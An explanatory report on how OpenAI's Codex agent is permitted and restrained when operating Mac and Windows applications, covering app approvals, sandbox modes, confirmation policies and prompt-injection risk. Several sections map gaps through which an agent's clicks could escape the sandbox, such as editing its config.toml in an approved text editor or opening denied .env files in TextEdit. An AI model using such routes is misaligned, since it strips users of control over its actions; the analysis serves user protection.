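# Permissions and safeguards for Codex's background computer use and memory (April 2026)

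## What did OpenAI release in April 2026, and what could Codex now see and do?

Codex is OpenAI's AI agent for writing software and, increasingly, for other work on a computer. A programmer describes a change, and Codex reads the code, edits the files and runs the necessary commands. On 16 April 2026, OpenAI released an update that let Codex operate ordinary Mac applications with its own cursor while the user worked on something else. The update also let Codex remember information from earlier tasks and added more than 90 plugins, which link it to outside tools and services.

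An agent with these abilities can read private messages, change settings and send things in its user's name. Several controls limit it. macOS, the Mac's operating system, must give Codex permission to view the screen and click. The user then decides which applications Codex may use. The operating system also limits what Codex's commands can do, and OpenAI has trained the underlying model to check with the user before risky steps. Memory and outside services have their own settings.

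### Codex before April

OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always on coding agent* calls that version a terminal and editor tool, which programmers used by typing requests in a command window or beside their code. OpenAI released a desktop app for the Mac on 2 February 2026 and a Windows version on 4 March. In *Introducing the Codex app* (2026), OpenAI presented the app as a place to supervise several agents at once and said that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month. Willison (2026), in *Introducing the Codex app*, found it a solid interface to the existing command-line agent and singled out its support for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a recurring kind of task, and automations, which run on a schedule.

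OpenAI's glossary defines an "agent" as the worker that reasons over context, uses tools and completes a task. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex works in a loop. It sends the user's request to the model, and the model's output names an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Codex carries out the action and calls the model again with the result, repeating this until the task is complete or the user cancels it. A thread is one such session, with all its prompts, outputs and actions. A user can run several threads at once and return to an old one later.

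Threads on the user's own machine run their commands in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the files and network those commands can reach. OpenAI said in February that, by default, Codex could edit files in the folder or branch where it was working and search a stored copy of the web. It had to ask for permission, known as an approval request, before running commands that needed more than this, such as network access. Users could also write rules that allowed particular commands without a request.

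These arrangements suit an agent that works through files and commands. OpenAI wrote in the same post that Codex rests on the premise that "everything is controlled by code". Many desktop programs have no code that can be called from outside, and the April update was aimed at those programs.

### The announcement of 16 April

OpenAI's launch post, *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), announced an update to Codex, which more than 3 million developers were then using every week. The main addition was background computer use, which lets Codex see, click and type in the applications on a Mac. Several agents can do this in parallel. OpenAI suggested using it to test apps, check changes to the visible part of a website, and work in programs that lack an API, the interface other programs would normally use to control them.

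Half of Codex's users were already giving it tasks other than coding, according to an OpenAI figure in launch coverage that Tsai quotes in *Codex for Almost Everything*. OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic, which had given its own agents, Claude Code and Cowork, control of users' computers a month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026).

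A plugin is a bundle the user installs. It can contain skills, links to outside services, and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The new plugins included Microsoft Suite, GitLab Issues, CircleCI and Atlassian Rovo, which helps manage the issue tracker Jira. A connected app is a service, such as Slack or Google Docs, that Codex reaches through the user's account. OpenAI's glossary calls these links "apps" or "connectors", but "apps" can be confused with the applications installed on the Mac.

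The memory preview let Codex remember preferences, corrections and facts that had taken time to gather, and use them in later tasks. Codex could also schedule work for itself and resume it days or weeks later, and it began to offer unprompted suggestions. In OpenAI's example, at the start of a working day Codex finds open comments in Google Docs, pulls related material from Slack, Notion and the user's code, and returns a prioritized list. To make that list, Codex has to read documents the user hasn't selected, across several accounts.

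The release also added image generation, help with code review and a built-in browser, which at launch was mainly for web pages running on the developer's own machine. The whole release went first to desktop app users signed in with a ChatGPT account. Computer use was initially limited to macOS and was due to arrive later in the EU and the UK.

### How Codex sees and operates an application

Most computer-using agents work from screenshots. IT Brief reported that GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI released in March, can operate a computer by reacting to screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. To save a document, for example, the model receives an image of the screen, identifies a grey rectangle in one corner as the Save button, and issues a click at those coordinates. A new screenshot then shows whether the click had any effect. This method works with almost any program, but the model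 has to infer from pixels what each element is, and a small error in position makes the click miss its target.

On the Mac, Codex can also read an application's accessibility tree, a structured text description of its windows, buttons and text fields. The tree exists mainly so that screen readers can describe the interface to people who cannot see it. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, published the day after launch, Codex works mostly from this tree and uses screenshots, clicks at coordinates and AppleScript (Apple's language for automating applications) only when it has to.

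The reviewer had decent evidence for this. MacStories had spent months in 2025 testing Sky, a Mac assistant, and learned that it worked from the accessibility tree. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had bought Sky's maker, Software Applications Incorporated (OpenAI, 2025). The company belonged to Ari Weinstein, who had earlier led Apple's Shortcuts team. Cassinelli, in *Shortcuts Lead Ari Weinstein, Now at OpenAI, Talking Computer Use for Codex*, credits Weinstein's team at OpenAI with the Codex feature. The reviewer also found a program named SkyComputerUseClient in the Codex plugin's files and saw the model refer to the accessibility tree in its visible reasoning.

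The tree is awkward to work with because it produces a lot of text about every element in a window, and the relevant button may be twenty levels down. Screenshots are still useful alongside it. Bonacci, who built a similar tool for use with any agent, explains in *Inside macOS window internals* (2026) that the tree shows what an agent can click, while the screenshot shows which element is meant when labels repeat or are missing. His tool clicks by position on surfaces the tree doesn't describe, such as a drawing canvas.

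According to OpenAI's manual page *Computer Use*, in a copy from 7 June 2026, Codex can access screen content, screenshots, windows, menus, keyboard input and the clipboard in the application it is operating. OpenAI tells users to assume that Codex may process anything visible in the application, including files they have opened. If the application is a web browser, Codex can act on pages where the user is already signed in, and the website may treat its clicks as the user's own.

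The same model processes all this material and the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Connected apps carry the same risk because inboxes and Slack channels contain text that other people wrote.

MacStories tried the feature on both short and long tasks. The reviewer asked Codex and a rival product, Perplexity's Personal Computer, to play the latest album by a masked band from Quebec, without naming the band. Both identified the band by searching the web. Personal Computer could not press Play with its AppleScript commands, while Codex used its virtual cursor to open the album in the Music app and start it. In another test, Codex scrolled through Slack channels, a social media timeline and a news reader in parallel, and summarized all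 three while the reviewer dealt with email. The longest task was still running after six hours. Codex had installed dozens of small automations in Apple's Shortcuts app, opened each one to check its output, and was using the errors to improve the instructions that had produced them.

The reviewer judged Codex slower than a skilled person but more precise than the competing products from Anthropic and Perplexity. One day of testing by an enthusiastic reviewer shows that Codex could do these things, but not how often it would get them wrong. A reader who commented on Tsai's post objected that they could do any task simple enough to trust to Codex just as quickly by hand, and would need to check anything longer from end to end.

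Codex can reach Slack messages in more than one way. It can click through the Slack application on the Mac, as it did in the MacStories test, or fetch the messages through a plugin. OpenAI recommends using a plugin where one exists. An app approval, which is the user's consent for Codex to operate a named application, allows Codex to click through Slack. The plugin instead requires the user to have connected a Slack account.

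### A cursor that leaves the user's alone

Desktop systems are generally designed for one pointer, one keyboard and one window in front. If a program imitates a mouse click in the ordinary way, macOS puts the click into the same stream of events as the physical mouse, and the user's pointer jumps to the location of the click. A program can instead bring its target window to the front, click, and send it back, but then the window the user was typing in is no longer in front. This is why earlier agents tended to take over the computer, and why Bonacci had advised developers to run them in a separate virtual computer.

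After the Codex launch, Bonacci looked for a way around the problem and found that software can send a click to a single application, and make it accept the input, without raising its window or moving the user's pointer. He worked this out from undocumented parts of macOS for his own tool, so OpenAI may have used a different method. In his version, games and the 3D program Blender ignore such clicks unless they are briefly in front.

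Codex appears on screen as an additional cursor, which can wiggle to show that the model is thinking. Users can follow the cursor, but much of the appeal is that they can ignore it. However, OpenAI asks users in its safety guidance to stay present when a task involves accounts, payments or credentials. It also asks them to cancel if Codex starts on the wrong window, which they can notice only if they are watching.

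### Where OpenAI described the safeguards

The April launch post covers Codex's abilities and availability but does not mention permissions, approvals or sandboxing for computer use. In February, by contrast, OpenAI's announcement of the Codex app included a paragraph on the sandbox and its defaults. According to the April post, Codex can use "all of the apps on your computer", but readers have to look elsewhere to learn that it must ask first.

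OpenAI's product manual sets out the macOS permissions and app approvals, though the June copy may differ from what users read in April. But the basic scheme was there from the start. On 17 April, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex App Computer Use*, described the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions and an "Always allow" choice for individual applications.

The rest is in OpenAI's system cards, which report safety tests of new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out six weeks before the launch and has a section on when the model should seek confirmation while operating a computer. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed a week after the launch, with new results on confirmations and prompt injection. Between the launch and the second card, OpenAI released Chronicle, an opt-in preview that builds memories from captures of the user's screen. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces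 Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature for developers* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement of 20 April, and 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases Codex ‘Chronicle’ feature for enhancing context, here’s how it works* adds that the preview was for Pro subscribers on the Mac.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card |
| 16 April | OpenAI launches background computer use, the memory preview and the new plugins |
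| 20 April | OpenAI releases Chronicle as a research preview |
| 23 April | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.5 system card |

MacStories ran its tests with GPT-5.4 and faster settings, so the March card for GPT-5.4 is a closer guide to what people used on launch day than the GPT-5.5 card. By early June, OpenAI listed both models for Codex subscribers. Both cards report tests of the models, and OpenAI notes that, with some exceptions, it ran the GPT-5.5 tests offline. The scores therefore do not measure what the Mac app's permission prompts would catch.

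By August 2026, OpenAI had combined Codex with ChatGPT and a product called Work in a single desktop app. *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT, Work, and Codex to Linux in Desktop Preview* (Lojo, 2026) describes the app as it arrived on Linux.

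## How does a user let Codex into an app, and what does that allow?

Before a newly installed Codex can operate other applications, the user has to add a plugin, give the Codex app two permissions in macOS, and then approve each application a task involves. OpenAI described these steps in its manual in late May 2026. A Chinese version from early May, Xiangyu Tutorials' *让 Codex 操作电脑*, already has the same approvals, prohibitions and safety advice, so OpenAI had published them within about three weeks of the launch.

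### From installation to the first click

The user opens the Computer Use page in the Codex app's settings and clicks Install. macOS then prompts the user for two permissions. Screen Recording lets Codex see the application it is working in, and Accessibility lets it click, type and navigate. OpenAI tells users to check these two permissions first if Codex later fails to see or control an application.

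The user can start a task by typing @Computer, or @ and an application's name, or by describing the job in ordinary words. Before using an application, Codex shows a request naming the application. OpenAI's manual gives the example of a request to use Calculator. The user can agree, or choose "Always allow", which lets Codex use that application in future tasks without asking.

OpenAI doesn't specify in the manual how long an ordinary approval lasts. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, calls it one-time access, while BestHub's *How Codex’s New Windows Support Lets AI See Screens and Control Apps* describes an approval for the session. The difference determines whether the user gets a second chance to refuse during a task that runs for six hours, or one that Codex resumes days later.

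A user can undo an "Always allow" by removing the application from the list in the Computer Use section of Codex's settings. Codex then has to ask again before using that application. To turn off computer use altogether, the user can disable Screen Recording or Accessibility for Codex in the Privacy & Security settings of macOS, as OpenAI's *Codex app settings* explains. Without Accessibility, Codex can't click or type in any application. Neither step affects screenshots Codex has already taken, to which OpenAI applies the user's ChatGPT data controls.

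### What macOS enforces and what Codex enforces

The two macOS permissions apply to the Codex app as a whole, so a user can't tell macOS to let Codex see Calculator but not Mail. According to heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*, with both permissions granted, "the app can fundamentally do anything on the computer". heise adds that Codex itself asks which applications it may use.

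heise's remark is a little too strong, since macOS still demands an administrator's password for some changes and keeps some files behind other permissions. But it is fair as a description of Codex's access to other applications. All the narrowing from "every application" to "these applications" happens in OpenAI's software.

If the user refuses the Accessibility permission, macOS blocks the Codex app from controlling other applications. If the user grants it but refuses Codex's request to use Mail, macOS has no record of that second refusal. A fault in Codex's own check could therefore let the agent use Mail, and macOS would not block it. OpenAI states that Codex can see and act only in the applications the user allows, but its manual does not explain how the app enforces this.

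macOS does sometimes ask about a particular application. The reviewer in TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* tried the combined desktop app that succeeded the separate Codex app, and gave it permission to use any application. It still asked before doing anything in one. macOS then put up its own request before ChatGPT could control Keynote, Apple's presentation program. This was probably the Automation permission, which macOS requires when one program sends commands directly to another, as AppleScript does. Ordinary clicks on Keynote's buttons would not normally trigger it, so it is not a general substitute for Codex's approvals.

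An app's maker may also be unable to keep an agent out. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *Signal Blocks OS AI Agents; macOS 27.3 Full Disk Access Changes* reported that the encrypted messenger Signal had stopped the AI assistants built into iPhones and Android phones from reading its screen. Signal said it could not do the same on the Mac. If Codex already has both system permissions, its own approval request is the main safeguard against it reading any Signal messages on display.

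Other companies use the same arrangement. When GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot agent control of desktop apps in October, it also combined the macOS Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions with a request for each app and a list of always-allowed apps that the user can reset. Developers who want per-app consent have to build most of it themselves, because the two macOS permissions don't provide it.

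### What the user cannot approve

Some limits apply whatever the user answers. Codex cannot automate terminal apps (programs for typing commands to the computer) or Codex itself, because OpenAI says this "could bypass Codex security policies". It also cannot authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts on the computer.

If Codex could operate a terminal or its own window, it could bypass its safeguards. Codex's own commands run under limits on file and network access, but a command it typed into a terminal window would run with the user's ordinary permissions. In its own window, it could approve its own requests or loosen its own settings.

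The ban on approving privacy prompts protects the system permissions in a similar way. An agent that could approve those prompts could give itself or another program access that the user had never granted.

OpenAI does not define "terminal apps" in the manual. Many code editors contain a terminal panel, and a user might well approve such an editor for a programming task. OpenAI does not say whether Codex can type into that panel.

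### What one approval covers

Users approve Codex for a whole application, rather than for a particular document, account or kind of action. Once the user agrees, Codex can use all its abilities in that application, including taking screenshots, typing and using the clipboard. OpenAI describes no read-only version. A user who approves Mail so that Codex can look up a delivery date also makes it able to open other messages, write a reply and press Send. Codex may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive step, but that depends on the model's own confirmations, which are a separate safeguard.

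Approving an application also gives Codex access to the files open in it. If a user has two spreadsheets open, one with a holiday budget and one with staff salaries, approval for the spreadsheet program covers both.

The clipboard is harder to restrict to one application. macOS normally shares one clipboard among all applications, so a password the user copied from a password manager may still be there when Codex pastes something into an approved text editor. This is more likely when Codex works in the background, because the user may keep copying and pasting at the same time. OpenAI doesn't specify whether Codex reads the clipboard when a task doesn't require it.

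Some applications also give access to others. Apple's iPhone Mirroring shows the user's phone in a window on the Mac. According to Huxiu's *洗个澡功夫，Codex 替我跟售后把退款要了回来* (2026), Codex can operate the phone through that window, for example to reproduce a bug in a phone app. The user would approve a single Mac application, but Codex could then reach phone apps that the user had never considered separately.

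### A browser signed in to a shop and a bank

Web browsers raise the same difficulty much more often. Suppose a user has signed in to an online shop and a bank in Chrome, and asks Codex to return a pair of shoes. Codex requests permission to use Chrome, and the user agrees. The request names only the browser, not the shop the user had in mind or the bank open in another tab.

After a user signs in, a website normally recognizes them by a token that the browser sends with each request. The token is the same whether the user or Codex clicked, so the site may treat Codex's actions as the user's own. The user's one approval covers both the shop and the bank, so a wrong click might place an unwanted order that the user can cancel, or send money that is much harder to recover.

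The sites largely determine what happens next. The bank may require a code from the user's phone before a transfer, while the shop may have a saved card and a button that buys an item at once. Codex's app approval includes no information about either arrangement. OpenAI advises users to review actions on websites as if they were taking them themselves, which they can do only if they are watching.

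Users may be away while Codex works in an app. Huxiu recounts how Jason Liu, an engineer at OpenAI, used Codex after someone stole a parcel he had ordered. The shop's support chat showed a 25-minute wait. Liu told Codex to check the chat window every five minutes, to check every minute once a support agent appeared, and to do what it could to get a refund. He then took a shower, and when he came back, Codex had completed the refund.

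This is a single success reported by an OpenAI employee, so it is little evidence of how often such errands go wrong. But Liu delegated a striking amount. Codex dealt with a company's support desk for him, in a matter involving money, while he was in another room.

"Always allow" still applies when the user later signs in to new accounts in the same browser. If a user chooses it for Chrome in May and signs in to a new bank account there in June, the May approval still covers the browser. Giving Codex a separate browser can limit the damage from a mistake. If the user signs in only to the shop in that browser, Codex will not find an open bank session there. OpenAI suggests a separate browser so that the user can keep browsing while Codex works.

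### Approvals for individual websites

Codex also has its own browser tools, including a browser built into the desktop app and a Chrome extension that lets it work in the user's regular browser. In *Codex app settings*, OpenAI says that Codex asks before using a website unless the user has put it on an allowlist. Removing a site from the separate blocklist lets Codex ask about it again, but does not approve it.

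With these tools, the user returning the shoes could approve the shop's website without approving the bank's. The approval would still cover more than the return, since the site also has pages for buying things and changing the delivery address.

The tools differ in which accounts they can reach. According to OpenAI's July 2026 help page *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser keeps its own cookies and sign-ins, while the Chrome extension uses the user's existing Chrome profile, including signed-in sessions and open tabs. Huxiu ranked computer use as the broadest form of access, followed by the Chrome extension and then the built-in browser.

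That ranking has become less reliable since Huxiu published it in June. Huxiu said the built-in browser could not handle tasks that need a login, but by July OpenAI's help page listed sign-in, saved passwords and extensions among the browser's features. If a user signs in to a bank there, Codex could use that session, much as it could in Chrome, although it should still ask before using the bank's site for the first time.

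By default, Codex also asks for permission before using a site, unless the user has already allowed that site or has chosen what OpenAI calls "a more permissive setting".

OpenAI describes these website lists as controls on its browser tools. It does not say that they apply when Codex operates Chrome through computer use, as it would any other Mac application. This distinction is easy to miss because OpenAI has used the name "@Chrome" in different ways. Its May manual used the name in an example of a computer use task, but *Using your computer and browser*, in a copy from August, lists @Chrome as a separate plugin alongside @Computer. A user who wants to approve each site separately can check that the approval request names a website.

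### What OpenAI only recommends

Alongside these controls, OpenAI gives users a list of precautions. Most of them ask for care that the software does not require.

| OpenAI's advice | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Give Codex one clear application or flow at a time | Codex asks about each new application, but can work across several in one task |
| Keep sensitive applications closed unless the task needs them | Codex needs an approval to use them; OpenAI describes no extra protection for sensitive ones |
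| Avoid tasks that need passwords or other secrets unless you can approve each step | Codex may ask before sensitive actions, but an app approval does not cover only one step |
| Stay present for account, security, privacy, network, payment and credential settings | Codex cannot approve privacy prompts or authenticate as an administrator; OpenAI describes no general check that the user is there |
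| Read each request before allowing an application | Codex shows the request and waits for an answer |
| Reserve "Always allow" for applications you trust Codex to use automatically | Codex offers the choice and remembers it |
| Cancel if Codex starts on the wrong window | The user can stop the task or take over at any time |

OpenAI advises users to close sensitive applications but does not say why. If Codex can see only the applications the user allows, an unapproved password manager should be as safe open as closed. Closing it is still a sensible precaution against a careless approval, an old "Always allow" setting or a fault in the permission check.

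The advice to stay present fits awkwardly with locked use, an option OpenAI added in May that lets Codex operate applications after the Mac has locked. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) presents it as a way to send Codex tasks from a phone while away from the computer. Locked use relies on the same plugin and the same two macOS permissions, and adds further safeguards.

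TechFinitive's reviewer let ChatGPT use any application for a test, but he would not do so in everyday use because he thought the rewards did not come close to justifying the risks.

### Windows, Europe and the later manual

OpenAI brought computer use to Windows on 29 May 2026, in version 26.527 of the app, as The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* reported. On Windows, Codex works on the active desktop and moves the user's own pointer. It cannot work in the background while the user keeps working in the same session.

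The permissions also differ on Windows. BestHub reports that Windows requires no equivalent of the Screen Recording and Accessibility grants, only that the target application be visible. BestHub's article is a repost, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own manual. If the report is right, a Windows user has no system permission to refuse or revoke, and relies more on Codex's own request for permission to use each application. Vaughan writes that Codex asks about each application on Windows because its clicks fall outside the sandbox and could land on anything visible on the screen.

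A user at a Windows computer can hardly miss an agent taking over the pointer, but the user may be elsewhere. OpenAI promoted the ability to connect to a Windows machine and "keep steering from your phone" in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*.

Computer use became available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland in June, on Windows and macOS, according to Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension*. The regional exclusions in the May manual are therefore out of date.

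By August, OpenAI had moved the setup into the ChatGPT desktop app, and its instructions called the agent ChatGPT. *Using your computer and browser* tells users to select ChatGPT, choose Work, open Plugins and install Computer Use. Mac users must still grant Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. Under Settings > Computer use, users can choose which desktop applications ChatGPT may use, remove entries from "Always-allowed apps" and review the websites they have allowed in Chrome. The built-in browser has its own list of sites, under Settings > Browser. This short guide does not repeat the prohibitions on terminal apps and administrator authentication, or say that OpenAI has lifted them.

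The app also has permission modes, such as "Full access". A September copy of OpenAI's Chinese manual page *权限* describes them as settings for local operations such as editing files, running commands and using the internet.

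## Does the sandbox contain an agent that clicks?

In a menu below the prompt box, the user can choose the default permissions, "Full access" or a custom configuration. Each choice sets the sandbox, which limits what Codex's commands can do, and the approval policy, which determines when Codex has to stop and ask. OpenAI designed both mainly for commands and file edits, and they do little to limit what Codex clicks on in an application the user has approved.

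### What the sandbox restricts

The *Sandbox* page of OpenAI's Codex manual lists three common modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace, which is the folder the user is working in plus temporary folders. The third mode, danger-full-access, removes the sandbox, so a command can do roughly what the user could do from a terminal.

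Codex recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control, where a system such as Git keeps a history of the files. For other folders, it recommends read-only mode, presumably because the user would have no history from which to restore a damaged file.

Workspace-write mode blocks network access by default, so a script Codex runs can't download a package or send a file to a server. If the user turns network access on, commands can reach any destination unless the user also limits them to a list of permitted domains. Web search still works while commands are offline, because by default it uses OpenAI's stored copy of the web.

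According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the .git, .agents and .codex folders stay read-only even inside the workspace. Git keeps a project's history in .git, and .codex can hold Codex's settings for the project. OpenAI does not explain why it protects these folders, but a command that could write to them might destroy the history needed to undo its mistakes, or loosen the rules for the next session.

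On a Mac, Codex relies on Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS. It starts each command through the system program sandbox-exec and supplies a profile, a list of rules for the chosen mode. macOS blocks anything the rules forbid. Programs that the command starts inherit the same limits, so a test script can't escape them by launching Git or a package manager. Five months before computer use arrived, Willison (2025) described this isolation as strong in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*.

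The sandbox does not depend on the model's judgment. If the model misunderstands a request and tries to delete a folder elsewhere on the disk, macOS blocks the command. OpenAI tells users that, with the sandbox, they "aren't just trusting the agent's intentions".

### When Codex has to ask

The approval policy has three common settings. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a small set it treats as safe, mostly read-only commands. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

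"Never" doesn't grant any access by itself, though it sounds like the most dangerous setting. If the user combines it with workspace-write, Codex still has to work within the sandbox. The app's Full access choice combines "never" with danger-full-access, so Codex runs without a sandbox and doesn't stop to ask for approval.

| Mode and policy | Codex edits a project file | Codex edits a file elsewhere or needs the network |
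|---|---|---|
| read-only, on-request | Codex asks first | Codex asks first |
| workspace-write, on-request | Codex goes ahead | Codex asks first |
| workspace-write, never | Codex goes ahead | The sandbox blocks it |
| danger-full-access, never | Codex goes ahead | Codex goes ahead |

When Codex does ask for approval, the user can grant it once or for the session. OpenAI's *Codex app features* advises choosing the narrowest option when in doubt. Some approval requests can go to a second model instead, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that requests to use an app through computer use still go to the user. OpenAI does not say whether the "never" policy also stops Codex from making those requests.

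Users can write rules that allow a command, forbid it, or make Codex ask first, based on the command's opening words. A rule that allows `cargo test` outside the sandbox lets Codex run one kind of test, while one that allows `python` lets it run almost any Python program there. OpenAI warns that rules this broad often remove the sandbox boundary.

On 8 May, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex internally in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The published configuration permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes, and its network policy requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The post covers commands, network destinations and logs in detail but does not discuss computer use, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier.

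### Why clicks are different

OpenAI acknowledges the limit in its manual page on computer use. File reads, file edits and shell commands (commands typed in a terminal) still follow the thread's sandbox and approval settings. But OpenAI warns that computer use "can affect app and system state outside your project workspace". What appears to be an earlier version of the page, without the section on locked use, contains the same warning, so the warning probably dates from close to the launch.

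OpenAI doesn't explain the technical reason, but it follows from how Seatbelt works. Seatbelt restricts the commands Codex starts and whatever those commands start. When Codex clicks Save in a word processor, the word processor writes the file with its usual permissions, and macOS doesn't check the write against Codex's Seatbelt profile.

The block on network access has the same gap. It stops a sandboxed command from contacting Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but Chrome has its own connection. The day after the launch, Vaughan pointed out that if a user is signed in to a company's live AWS account in Chrome, Codex can see and operate it there.

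The ban on terminal apps blocks the most obvious way around the sandbox, but it does not cover text editors. Codex stores its default sandbox mode and approval policy in a settings file named config.toml. Codex could presumably open that file in an approved editor and change the mode. OpenAI does not say whether anything in Codex prevents this.

A connected app's tool for deleting records can be labeled destructive, and Codex must then ask the user before calling it. OpenAI describes no such label for a Delete button in a Mac application, so the model has to recognize what the button does and decide whether to ask.

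### One setting, changed two ways

TextEdit, the Mac's basic word processor, creates new documents as rich text by default. Suppose a user has a project open in workspace-write mode with the on-request policy and asks Codex to make TextEdit use plain text instead.

Codex could do this with `defaults write`, a macOS command that changes an application's stored preferences. TextEdit's preferences are outside the workspace. According to *codex-core*, a guide in Codex's source code from March 2026, the Seatbelt profile gives commands read access to Mac preferences, and a note on the latest change describes that access as read-only. The sandbox should therefore block the command, and Codex would have to ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox.

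Codex could also open TextEdit and click Plain Text in the settings window. It would first ask to use TextEdit, unless the user had previously chosen "Always allow." Codex may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive step, but changing the text format hardly counts as one.

The entries marked "inferred" below follow from OpenAI's documentation, which does not work through this case.

| | Shell command | Clicks in TextEdit |
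|---|---|---|
| Control that applies | Sandbox and approval policy | App approval; the sandbox does not restrict TextEdit (inferred) |
| Who decides | The user, about this command (inferred) | The user, about TextEdit as a whole; nobody if it is already on the "Always allow" list |
| Record in the thread | The command and its result | Codex's actions in the app, in less exact form (inferred) |
| Record in the review pane | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |

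The review pane is the part of the Codex app where users check changes before keeping them. OpenAI's *Review* explains that the pane works only for projects in a Git repository and reflects the state of that repository. It includes the user's own edits and omits anything Codex did outside the repository, so it is not a log of Codex's actions. TextEdit's preferences are not part of the project, so a change made to them by either method would not show up in the pane.

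The user is still better off with the command. The approval request covers one specific action, and the command stays in the thread, where the user can read it later and reverse it. If Codex clicks instead, the user may have to work out from Codex's account which setting it changed and what the old value was.

But if the setting is stored in the project, as some code editors' settings are, Codex could edit the file by command without asking, because workspace-write already allows it. The review pane would show the changed lines and let the user revert them. OpenAI warns that if Codex clicked through the editor's settings window instead, the change might not appear in the pane until the editor had saved it to disk and the project tracked it.

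Reverting the project's files in the review pane would not undo changes made elsewhere, such as the dozens of shortcuts Codex installed in the MacStories test.

Organizations can also export logs from Codex, though this is off by default. OpenAI says these logs record events such as approval decisions and tool results. Its examples don't include clicks, so a company that needs a record of computer use would have to check what the logs contain.

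### Can a user stop Codex reading a file?

The sandbox modes restrict writing and network access much more than reading. OpenAI writes that the sandbox limits what Codex can touch, "typically to the current workspace", which many users would take to include reading.

In April 2026, Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, part of a guide to using Codex, warned that users could not yet stop Codex from reading files or folders. Duke noted that OpenAI's documentation described read access as configurable, but Duke had found that Codex could read almost anything on the computer "regardless of your configuration".

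Codex sends the output of commands to the model, which runs on OpenAI's servers. If a command prints a file containing a password, the password goes to OpenAI even if network access is turned off for the command.

The documentation Duke disputed probably resembled what appears to be an earlier version of OpenAI's *Sandbox*. In it, OpenAI says users can define a permission profile, a named set of rules for files and network access, and block files from being read by setting a path or pattern to "none". OpenAI suggests using this to keep local secrets unreadable while still letting Codex edit the project. For example, a rule for `**/*.env` would cover the .env files in which programmers often keep passwords and access keys.

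If Duke tested only the standard modes, its result is expected, because those modes allow broad reading. If it tested a profile with a deny rule, the rule failed. Duke gives no version number or test procedure, so readers can't tell which it tested. But this was a first-hand finding from people who knew what OpenAI had promised in its documentation, and a user with secrets on disk had good reason to take it seriously.

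OpenAI was changing this part of Codex at the time. On 25 April, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* that, as of version 0.125, profiles persisted between turns and when a command requested wider access. If they had not persisted before, a deny rule could have lapsed partway through a session, which would fit what Duke saw. In March, Codex on Windows could not enforce some read restrictions. According to *codex-core*, it would not run under profiles with those restrictions, rather than run with weaker protection.

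By June, a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Codex Permission Profiles*, presented the profiles as a beta release. The poster described read, write and deny rules that the operating system enforces, and told readers to check the disclaimer in the documentation. A later sample configuration from OpenAI lists the three older modes alongside built-in profiles with similar names.

Problems with the sandbox continued into the autumn. Version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, fixed a bug in which permission updates and child threads, the sessions that Codex starts for parts of a task, could lose sandbox restrictions, according to OpenAI's notes as reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It is unclear from the notes whether those restrictions included rules against reading. OpenAI also updated its sandbox documentation in that release to explain profiles and file rules.

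Duke's statement therefore no longer accurately describes what OpenAI offers. Users can test whether a deny rule holds on a particular machine. On a Mac, `codex sandbox macos` runs another command inside the sandbox, with options to choose a profile and log whatever the sandbox blocks. Someone who has denied access to .env files can use it to try to print one.

Even a working deny rule leaves some secrets exposed. Programs also receive passwords and keys through environment variables, which are values held in memory and passed between programs, and Vaughan describes a separate setting for filtering them. Clicking may also expose secrets. If the user has approved TextEdit, Codex could presumably open the .env file there and read it from the window, because the deny rule restricts only Codex's commands and TextEdit opens the file with its own access.

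## When does the model itself stop and ask?

OpenAI has trained the model to pause and ask before it sends an email or places an order. In an application the user has approved, this is often the last check before Codex acts. OpenAI calls its written rules for these pauses the confirmation policy.

Unlike an app approval, a confirmation appears only if the model recognizes that its next step is risky. If the model misses the risk, Codex proceeds without asking the user.

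### Operator's confirmations

OpenAI was already using confirmations in January 2025 in Operator, a research preview of an agent that operated a web browser. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. For a shoe purchase, for example, the policy required a safeguard at the payment step, because searching and going to the checkout don't commit the user's money. Operator was also supposed to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and stock trades.

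OpenAI first tested the model without these safeguards on 100 tasks resembling those it expected users to request. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

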